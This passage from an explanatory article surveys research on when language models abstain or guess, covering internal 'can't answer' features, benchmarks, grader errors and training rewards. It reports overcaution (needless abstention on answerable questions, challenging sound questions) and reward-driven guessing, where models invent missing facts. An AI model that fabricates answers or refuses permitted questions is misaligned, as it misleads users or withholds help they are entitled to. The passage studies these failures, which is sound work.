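The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default in any conversation. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When a question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features for Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

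This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but does not know the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name one. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

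These examples are few and come from one model, and they explain the mechanism only partly. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a similar weakness in two other models. It used 12,293 factual prompts and separated errors that drew on strong associations with the subject from errors that did not. For example, a model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may correctly say that he studied there, but may also wrongly say that he was born there. In LLaMA-3-8B, internal classifiers distinguished unassociated errors from correct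 answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.58 to 0.69. The probability of the answer distinguished associated errors from correct answers no better than chance (0.49).

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something about the subject, even if what it recalls doesn't answer the question. Wrong answers that draw on such recall, called associated errors, made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. The internal signals therefore work worst on the famous people and places that users are likely to ask about.

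### Two questions that one score can confuse

So far, p has been a single number. It combines the probability a that the question has an answer at all with the probability r that the model's answer is right if it does:

p = a × r

A model asked which Harry Potter film came out in 2008 might be 90% sure of its choice if there was such a film (r = 0.9), but only 60% sure that there was one (a = 0.6). Then p is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With c = 4 the model should not answer, but a system that used only the 90% would. When r is low, the system can search again or say that it does not know, but when a is low, it should examine the question.

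Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether the usual signals measure both. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters each answered 240 or 300 questions from the public SelfAware set, half of them unanswerable. Wagner trained classifiers on the model's confidence in its answer, taken from its token probabilities, and on its internal activity at the end of the question. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

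| Source | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal activity | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The models' confidence was a fair guide to whether an answer was right, but a poor guide to whether the question had an answer. They were generally about as confident when they answered an unanswerable question as when they got an answerable one wrong. Their internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, and in the three largest models it also predicted right answers at least as well as confidence did. The figures in the first column are less certain because the models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly.

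The scores of 0.97 to 0.99 are less impressive than they look, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical and a classifier that used only the words of the question, without a language model, reached 0.87. Wagner therefore ran a harder test with CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. The sample contained 500 questions with a false presupposition and 500 without.

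| Signal on CREPE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| P(IK) | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premises are sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Internal activity | 0.69–0.78 |

Internal activity was still the best signal in every model, but by a much smaller margin. This supports a weaker version of Wagner's main finding, that a model can answer a question with a false premise as fluently as any other question, while its confidence barely indicates that the premise is false.

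This matters in practice because telling a model to look for false assumptions also makes it challenge many sound questions. When given this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner gave the instruction only for the questions that the internal classifier rated most doubtful, the rates fell to 42% and 14%. If one question in four had a false premise, as in CREPE, about half of the model's challenges would be justified, up from 30%, but it would miss more false premises.

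Wagner also tested a policy of answering only when both scores passed a threshold. The policy could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and give at most half of the wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 12 of 16 right answers in the test, while a threshold on confidence alone kept 5 and a formula that merged the two scores kept 13. These numbers are too small to rank the two methods that use both scores, but they support using both.

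Semantic entropy also seems to be a poor test of answerability. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared methods for telling answerable from unanswerable questions on ten models and three question sets. Semantic entropy's average AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.60 depending on the model, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. One likely reason is that a model can give the same invented answer every time to an unanswerable question, and many different answers to a hard but answerable one.

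### Models that answer despite the signal

A model might be expected to abstain when its internal activity marks a question as unanswerable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* with five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They gave the models mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by removing a necessary fact, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. In one problem, the models had to evaluate an expression containing the symbol ⊗, which was not defined.

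On 284 such problems, the models abstained between 17% and 54% of the time. Otherwise they invented the missing information, such as a delivery charge of $9.99, or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the worst at abstaining, invented an answer to 28% of the problems and failed to finish on 55%.

Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using language models' internal activity as they reasoned. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and was mostly above 80% by the end. The models could also often identify the flaw in an unsolvable problem. When the researchers interrupted runs that would never have finished and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained in more than half of the cases.

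"Knowingly" is still a strong word for this. The reasoning sometimes mentions that information may be missing, so a late classifier may be detecting a point the model already wrote down and then dropped. The models were also asked to explain why each problem was unanswerable, which told them that it was.

The signal was still useful for getting models to abstain. When the classifier judged a problem unsolvable, the system inserted a reminder not to make assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if anything was missing. Abstention by R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one percentage point. Qwen3-14B, which had the highest abstention rate at the start, rose from 54% to 78%. In a follow-up test, stopping the reasoning early without the reminder made all three models invent more answers.

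Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation for why the signal often fails to stop the model from answering. They compared the logits of the most likely token to start an answer and the most likely token to start an abstention, just before the model began its reply. The answer token's lead was lower for unanswerable questions in every model, but the difference still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the model that promote answering mostly act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. This is nearly the opposite of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining is the default and recognition overrides it. The studies used different models and methods, so language models may not all share a single mechanism.

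### What a classifier does not prove

If a classifier can predict ignorance from a model's internal activity, the information is present, but the model may not use it. The activity also represents the question, so a classifier can succeed by detecting the question's topic or style, as the word test on SelfAware showed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) notes that just before a model writes a name, its activity must contain what it needs to produce that name. A classifier that detects an answer at that point may have found only the next word, which the model could go on to reject.

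Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal in its internal activity by changing that activity and observing whether the model's behaviour changes, a method called steering. Kumaran and colleagues did this for confidence in Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between the model's average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to the model's activity or subtracted it. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that the model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer.

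The evidence is weaker for a general signal of ignorance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the pattern of activity that best detects a concept usually differs from the one that best changes behaviour. In three models, the best detector of truthfulness shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did.

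They also steered the models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model's wrong answer varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. Steering thus did little about these repeated errors, which semantic entropy also misses. The "unknown" pattern may not represent ignorance, because most of the examples used to define it were questions on which the model already abstained.

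A developer with access to a model's internal activity can use a classifier to block or flag answers, even if the model itself makes no use of that information. Users of most commercial chatbots lack this access. The classifier may also fail on a new kind of question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that classifiers for missing information transfer between question sets that are unanswerable for the same reason, and cites earlier work in which error detectors failed to transfer to all of ten tasks. Wagner's SelfAware classifiers were almost perfect on their own questions but scored only 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE. Another approach is to train the model itself to act on these signals.

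## What tests of abstention have found

Researchers have tested whether systems can recognise a missing answer since at least 2001. TREC, a yearly evaluation of search technology run by the US standards agency NIST, added a question-answering contest in 1999. From 2001, about one question in ten had no known answer in the contest's collection of news articles, and a system earned credit on those questions only by returning "NIL".

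In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang made unanswerable questions much harder to spot. For SQuAD 2.0, they paid people to write more than 50,000 questions, each about a Wikipedia paragraph that contained a plausible answer but not a correct one. A strong program scored 86% on the original SQuAD but only 66% on the new version, measured by how closely its words matched the reference answers. About half of the test questions had no answer, so abstaining every time would have scored about 50%.

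### AbstentionBench

In TREC and SQuAD 2.0, questions are unanswerable only because the text does not contain the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to cover more reasons. They shortlisted 82 datasets, kept those that included questions on which a model should abstain, and added some of their own. The benchmark has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions in six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. It also includes answerable questions, to detect needless abstention. To make unanswerable mathematics and science problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final sentence of standard exam questions.

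The test covered 20 models, all now old. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The table gives average results for nine of the models.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
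| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen 2.5 32B, further trained to reason) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B (Llama 3.3 70B, further trained to reason) | 81% | 46% |

Recall varied enormously between the datasets behind these averages. It was nearly perfect on a set of questions that nobody can answer, such as those about future events. It was almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

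Model size made almost no difference among the Llama 3.1 models in the table, even though the largest has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. Kirichenko and colleagues' full results also include Tülu 3, a set of models built from the same Llama 3.1 base models but trained with a different, openly published process. The finished 70B Tülu 3 model had a recall of 66%, compared with 51% for the 8B model. The effect of size may therefore depend on how the models are trained.

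Training for reasoning had a much larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues report that it lowered abstention by 24% on average, which the figures in the table show to mean percentage points. Recall fell by 20 points for the Llama model and 28 for the Qwen model, which are relative drops of 30% and 39%. It fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning training helps most. The models often invented the missing information. They also expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers.

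Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not raise its abstention recall, and sometimes lowered it. The evidence that reasoning reduces abstention recall is weaker for OpenAI's o1. Its recall was only three points below GPT-4o's, and changing its reasoning effort gave mixed results.

The Tülu models also show how abstention changes during training, because their developers released a copy after each stage. The model first learns to imitate example replies, then trains on which of two replies people prefer, and finally goes through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

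| Abstention recall after each stage | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% |
| Example replies | 43% | 57% |
| Preferences | 53% | 67% |
| Checkable tasks | 51% | 66% |

Most of the gain came from the preference stage. The last stage reduced recall by only one or two points, far less than the drop in the two reasoning models. Questions with missing context were an exception. The 8B model's recall on them fell sharply in the first stage, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example replies covered few such questions.

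A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question. One that described when the model should not give a direct answer raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar instruction raised the recall of the base version of Qwen3 14B on AbstentionBench from 39% to 60%, while precision fell from 91% to 86%.

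### Newer models on similar tests

The comparison in *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the most recent models with published AbstentionBench scores. It used one dataset for each scenario. The table shows abstention recall.

| Type of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Ambiguous social situation | 100% | 84% | 96% |
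| Controversial opinion | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Mathematics problem with a missing fact | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Answer has changed | 73% | 36% | 20% |

Models seem to have improved little on false premises and incomplete mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had a recall of 50% on the same false-premise set and 57% on the same mathematics set when the British government re-ran the test that Kirichenko and colleagues built. Even these modest gains are uncertain, because the percentages in the table suggest that Pan and colleagues used small samples, perhaps 27 false premises and 53 mathematics problems.

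The last row probably makes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 look worse than they are. AbstentionBench counts a question as stale if its answer changed between October and December 2024, after the original models' training data ended. A newer model may have learned the new answer. If Pan and colleagues kept the original dates, such a model would lose marks for answering correctly. Under the instructions for the British version, users choose new dates for each model.

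Other recent tests support the finding on reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions and found that the reasoning models did worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which used 6,069 instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings, and the three sizes of the model abstained about equally often. The original results on size and reasoning therefore extend beyond 2024 models, though none of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

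### AA-Omniscience

AbstentionBench mostly uses questions that nobody could answer as worded. A model should also abstain when a question has an answer that it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 difficult factual questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tool and are told that admitting they do not know is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

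The main score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

This is the scoring rule from the first section with c = 1, so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining every time scores 0. The test also has a "hallucination rate":

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Because the denominator excludes right answers, the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly equals the rate multiplied by the share it did not get right.

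In the autumn 2026 standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 but had the highest accuracy, 68%. The table's other figures for these two models are calculated from these numbers, and its third model is invented for comparison.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Score |
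|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Invented model | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50% | −20 |

The invented model has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.1 but gives almost twice as many wrong answers. It answers far fewer questions correctly, which leaves many more that it could get wrong. A model can also get a low rate by abstaining often. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its score was not among the three highest. It must therefore have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

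Which of the two real models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. With c = 4, Carbon would score about 40 and Fable 5.1 about −20.

Scores have risen quickly. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8. By March 2026 the top score that Artificial Analysis reported was 33. The score of 54 comes from version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is larger than the rise in scores. Models do not seem to have gained by memorising the tenth of the questions that are public, since their scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average.

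Much of the progress may come from models knowing more rather than from better recognising what they don't know. The best accuracy at launch was 39%, and a model that knows more answers needs to abstain less often. Carbon's low rate shows that at least one leading model has also become much better at abstaining. At launch, Jackson and colleagues found that larger models knew more but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, which fits the AbstentionBench finding on size.

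### ArcticAbstain

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed a test called ArcticAbstain that distinguishes a general habit of abstaining from abstaining because the right answer is missing. They used language models to draft and check 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers about the Arctic. Each question has two versions. The first offers the right answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering". The second replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one.

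Eight models answered each version three times at high reasoning effort. A perfect model would never abstain on the first version and always abstain on the second. The first column of results below is estimated from other figures that Wilcox and colleagues published.

| Model | Right, when the right option was present | Abstained, right option present | Abstained, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
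| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57% | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% |

Removing the right answer from the options raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. After Wilcox and colleagues corrected for testing eight models at once, the change was statistically significant for just two, Fable 5.1 and Astra. Abstention rates varied far more between models, from zero to almost two-thirds of questions that had a right option.

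A simple recall score would rank Astra far above the other models, and its caution did have a benefit, since it chose a wrong option only about 3% of the time when the right one was present. When the right option was removed, that rose to 26%. Astra had answered about 34% of the questions correctly, but its abstention rate rose by only 11 points, so it apparently chose another option for most of those questions. The other models did this even more. They may compare the options with one another and choose the most plausible, much as a search engine always ranks some page first.

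No expert in Arctic science checked the questions, and Wilcox and colleagues did not measure how many contain errors. If an option marked wrong is defensible, a model that chooses it loses marks unfairly. This problem affects the main comparison less because the two versions share the question and three wrong options.

### Errors in judging and labelling

Tests with free-form answers need a judge to decide what counts as abstaining, and the judge makes mistakes. The AbstentionBench judge detected 83% of the abstentions that people had marked, and its other published figures imply that it also labelled about 9% of ordinary answers as abstentions. If those rates held everywhere, a model with a true recall of 90% would appear to have 76%, and one with 50% would appear to have 46%, so a 40-point gap would shrink to 30. The error rates must vary by dataset, however, because some measured scores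 are close to 0% or 100%, and fixed rates would keep scores between about 9% and 83%.

The estimate of 88% accuracy comes from only about 150 replies, and Pan and colleagues cite 82.3% for the same judge. The judge's instructions are also flawed because they include the dataset's own label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relies on this label will tend to classify borderline replies in the model's favor, as abstentions when the model should abstain and as answers when it should answer.

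Needless abstention may be more common than the original results suggest. Kirichenko and colleagues found precision close to 100% on most datasets. The British re-run, which used Llama 3.1 8B as both the tested model and the judge, matched the original recall of 66%, but its overall precision was only 54%. Almost half of the model's abstentions were on questions it should have answered. The re-run used at most 100 questions from most datasets, and a few datasets with many needless abstentions could lower the overall precision.

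Changing the judge makes scores hard to compare. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used a newer model as judge and 100 questions from each of 18 datasets, so its results cannot be compared directly with the original ones. Automatic scoring without a language model can fail too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models refrain from calling a software tool that does not fit the request. One model wrote its calls in a format the scoring program could not read, so the program counted them as no calls and credited the model with 97.5% correct abstention.

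The labels in the datasets can also be wrong, and the judge's instructions include a warning about this. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a version of Natural Questions, a set of real web searches, because a model could answer many of its "unanswerable" questions without the accompanying text. When many labels are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly cannot get full marks, and small differences between good models mean little.

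### Does a score carry over to other questions?

Multiple-choice tests avoid having to judge free text, but they change the task. The options suggest that one of them is right, while an explicit option to abstain signals that declining is allowed. *Abstain-R1* (2026) removed that option from one standard test because it makes "I don't know" a correct choice, so the question becomes formally answerable.

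AbstentionBench allows a rough comparison of free-answer and multiple-choice questions, because Kirichenko and colleagues made three of its datasets by the same method of deleting the context. In the British re-run, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the unanswerable problems in the free-answer dataset, but on only 51% and 58% in the two multiple-choice datasets. The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the format may not explain the whole gap, but a score in one format is still a poor predictor of a score in the other.

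Abstaining in one scenario also does not reliably predict abstaining in another. In Pan and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 had the highest recall of the three models on false premises but the lowest on unknown answers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues' *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found an even wider spread in questions about videos of home interiors. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 86% of questions about information the video did not show, such as who had put a vase on a table, but on only 4% of questions with an unclear reference, such as what was on "the white cabinet" when there were several. Its overall recall was 43%, the highest of any model, compared with 91% for people.

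Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1% of the unanswerable questions about the videos, but its abstention rate was 100% on two of the datasets that Pan and colleagues used. The rate therefore varies with the test.

The wording of the instructions can change a score just as much. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports tests on exam questions with images, about half of them altered to be unanswerable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable questions when it was allowed but not specifically encouraged to abstain. Instructions that stressed the consequences of a wrong answer raised this to 41.7% and lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by only one point. The same instructions raised GPT-5's abstention rate from 4.9% to 37.2% and lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points. Merely asking GPT-5 to state its confidence raised its abstention rate about as much, to 39.0%.

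Adding a second copy of Claude to check the first one's answers raised abstention on the unanswerable questions to 82.9%, even without the stronger instructions. But it also cut accuracy on the answerable questions from 60.7% to 38.2%, so on this test the check would not have been worthwhile for most values of c below about 0.3.

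## How grading and training teach models to guess or to abstain

Instructions can make a model abstain more often on a particular test, but its behaviour without them depends mostly on its training. Developers judge that training partly by test scores, so how tests score "I don't know" can influence what models learn.

### Why most tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces false answers to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work them out. The paper proves that a model whose probabilities fit its training text will get some of these facts wrong. Roughly, if one in five of the birthdays in the text appears only once, the model should give a wrong birthday at least one time in five. Later training could prevent these errors by teaching the model to reply "I don't know".

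The paper argues that models still guess because of how they are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention (c = 0 in the scoring rule from the first section), so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. This also applies to systems that search, because a guess after a failed search might still earn the point.

The paper surveys ten popular tests, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a fabrication. Several tests use a language model as the grader, and it may sometimes accept a wrong guess.

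As the first section explained, the proposed remedy is to state a confidence target in each question, with a matching penalty for mistakes (nine points for a target of 0.9, for example). The paper proposes adding these targets to existing tests because, it argues, separate tests of hallucination would have little influence while most other scores still reward guessing. Testers could then ask the same questions with different targets and check whether the model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the target.

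The proof about grading is hard to dispute, but it covers only what a model should do to maximise its score. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". Whether popular tests keep developers from reducing guesswork is an empirical question, and some later evidence suggests they don't. The best score on AA-Omniscience, a separate test that penalises wrong answers, rose sharply in about a year, although some of the gain came from models knowing more. OpenAI's own summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less. Developers can evidently make progress before the mainstream tests change.

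A stated target also helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and acts on the estimate. GPT-4o did so only loosely in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. A model might learn to be careful only when a question mentions a penalty, and users' questions rarely do. The paper acknowledges that the categories "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" leave out other useful replies, such as a clarifying question or an answer that omits doubtful details.

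### What a reward for correct answers does during training

The evidence about training rewards is more direct. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to training questions, a program gives each reply a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded replies more likely. Commonly, a right answer earns 1 and anything else, including abstaining, earns 0. If the model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 on average, which is more than it would get by abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better.

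Most of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the reply's advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages it (if positive) or discourages it (if negative). Suppose a model writes eight replies, of which one is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions:

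| Reply | Reward for correctness only | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.98 |
| Abstention (3) | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.54 |
| Wrong (4) | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.90 |

With the correctness-only reward, training discourages abstentions exactly as much as wrong answers. If none of the eight replies is right, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. So training on questions that all have answers sometimes discourages abstention but never encourages it.

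In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how quickly this can happen. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to search 21 million Wikipedia passages. Their training method was the one that had produced Search-R1, the agent that kept answering even when its search tool reported a miss. They then tested the model on questions whose evidence they had deleted from the collection, and told it that it could abstain. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

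The original 47% reflected general caution as well as good judgement. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there, so the untrained model must have abstained on roughly 40% of the questions whose evidence was still in the collection. Some of those abstentions were reasonable because the model often failed to find the evidence. Training therefore removed much needless caution as well as useful caution.

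The same reward gives an agent no reason to check the first answer it finds. When Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the collection, Search-R1 gave the false answer to 66% of the questions it had previously got right, even though the true source was still available. It also searched less, averaging 1.89 searches per question instead of 2.49. But the model it was built from gave the false answer to 61% of the questions it had previously got right, so most of this weakness predates the training.

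Correctness-only rewards do not always affect abstention this much. Training the Tülu models on checkable tasks barely lowered their abstention recall on AbstentionBench. Yang and colleagues trained and tested on similar questions, which may explain part of the difference.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest remedy is to train a model further (fine-tune it) on example replies, some of which are "I don't know". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one version of this, R-Tuning, in *TruthRL*. They had a model answer each training question 256 times and, if every answer was wrong, replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They compared R-Tuning with other kinds of training, using one set of questions for training and four for testing. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages.

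| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" examples | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, correctness only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The "I don't know" examples had little effect here, good or bad. They had a much larger effect on Qwen2.5-7B without retrieved passages, where wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 11.3%, but right answers also fell by more than half, from 22.7% to 9.8%.

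A model fine-tuned in this way also abstained on questions where abstaining made no sense, apparently because it had not learned when to say "I don't know". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained 91.3% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

Training on more examples of refusal does not reliably make a model abstain more. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a search agent on worked examples, some of which ended in a refusal. The agent refused 10.9% of test questions when 10% of the examples were refusals, 13.1% when 20% were, and 10.7% when 30% were. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 53.0% with no refusal examples to 50.5% with 30%.

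Fine-tuning can also teach a model to choose between answering, asking for a missing detail and abstaining. In an example from *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026), a user asks "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" and a system says yes, because the law grants it after two years' service, without finding out that the user has worked for only 14 months. Baidya fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to make this choice. It abstained on 58.1% of the questions that called for it, compared with 13.3% for a system without this training, and the share of fabricated answers fell from 42.7% to 33.8%.

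A short instruction substantially increased abstention in several experiments in earlier sections, so Baidya's conclusion that only training can produce abstention is too strong. Baidya bases it on three retrieval systems that lacked such training and mostly answered anyway.

### Adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning

Another option is to keep rewarding correctness but include training questions whose correct reply is "no answer". It is hard to choose how many of these to include. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with questions about time, which are easy to make unanswerable by changing a date. One asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but he was her husband from 1968 to 1974. Her previous marriage had ended in 1965, so the question has no answer.

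They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on examples of step-by-step reasoning, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, and a right answer earned up to 2, depending on how closely its wording matched the reference. Any other answer earned nothing, apart from a small reward for using the required format. The table shows the results for different shares of unanswerable training questions.

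| Unanswerable training questions | Abstained, unanswerable test questions | Abstained, answerable test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 123 of 322 (38%) | 228 of 2,544 (9%) |
| 50% | 322 of 322 (100%) | 2,544 of 2,544 (100%) |

With an even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, the model learned to abstain on everything, which is understandable given the reward. Always abstaining earns 0.5 points on average. Always answering earns more only if the model's answers to the answerable half average more than 1 point out of 2, which is difficult for such a small model. When 12.4% of the questions are unanswerable, always abstaining earns only 0.124 points, and answers to the rest need to average just over 0.14 points to earn more.

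Even with the better mix, the training did not carry over to other subjects. On 3,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, the version trained on the easier time questions abstained on only 11 of 1,531 unanswerable ones. Before any training, it had abstained on 1,266 of them, but also on 1,047 of the answerable ones. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning carried over better. On SQuAD 2.0, a 7-billion-parameter version's correct abstentions rose from 193 to 1,062, but its abstentions on answerable questions also rose, from 19 to 330. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, it still failed to abstain on more than 80% of the unanswerable ones.

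How often an agent refuses to answer depends on its earlier training as well as on the share of unanswerable questions in its training data. When Zhang and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, an agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. An agent that had first learned to search from worked examples refused only 1.8%.

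### Giving abstention its own reward

A three-way reward scores an abstention below a right answer and above a wrong one, so it does not require labels for which questions are unanswerable. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule with c = 1.

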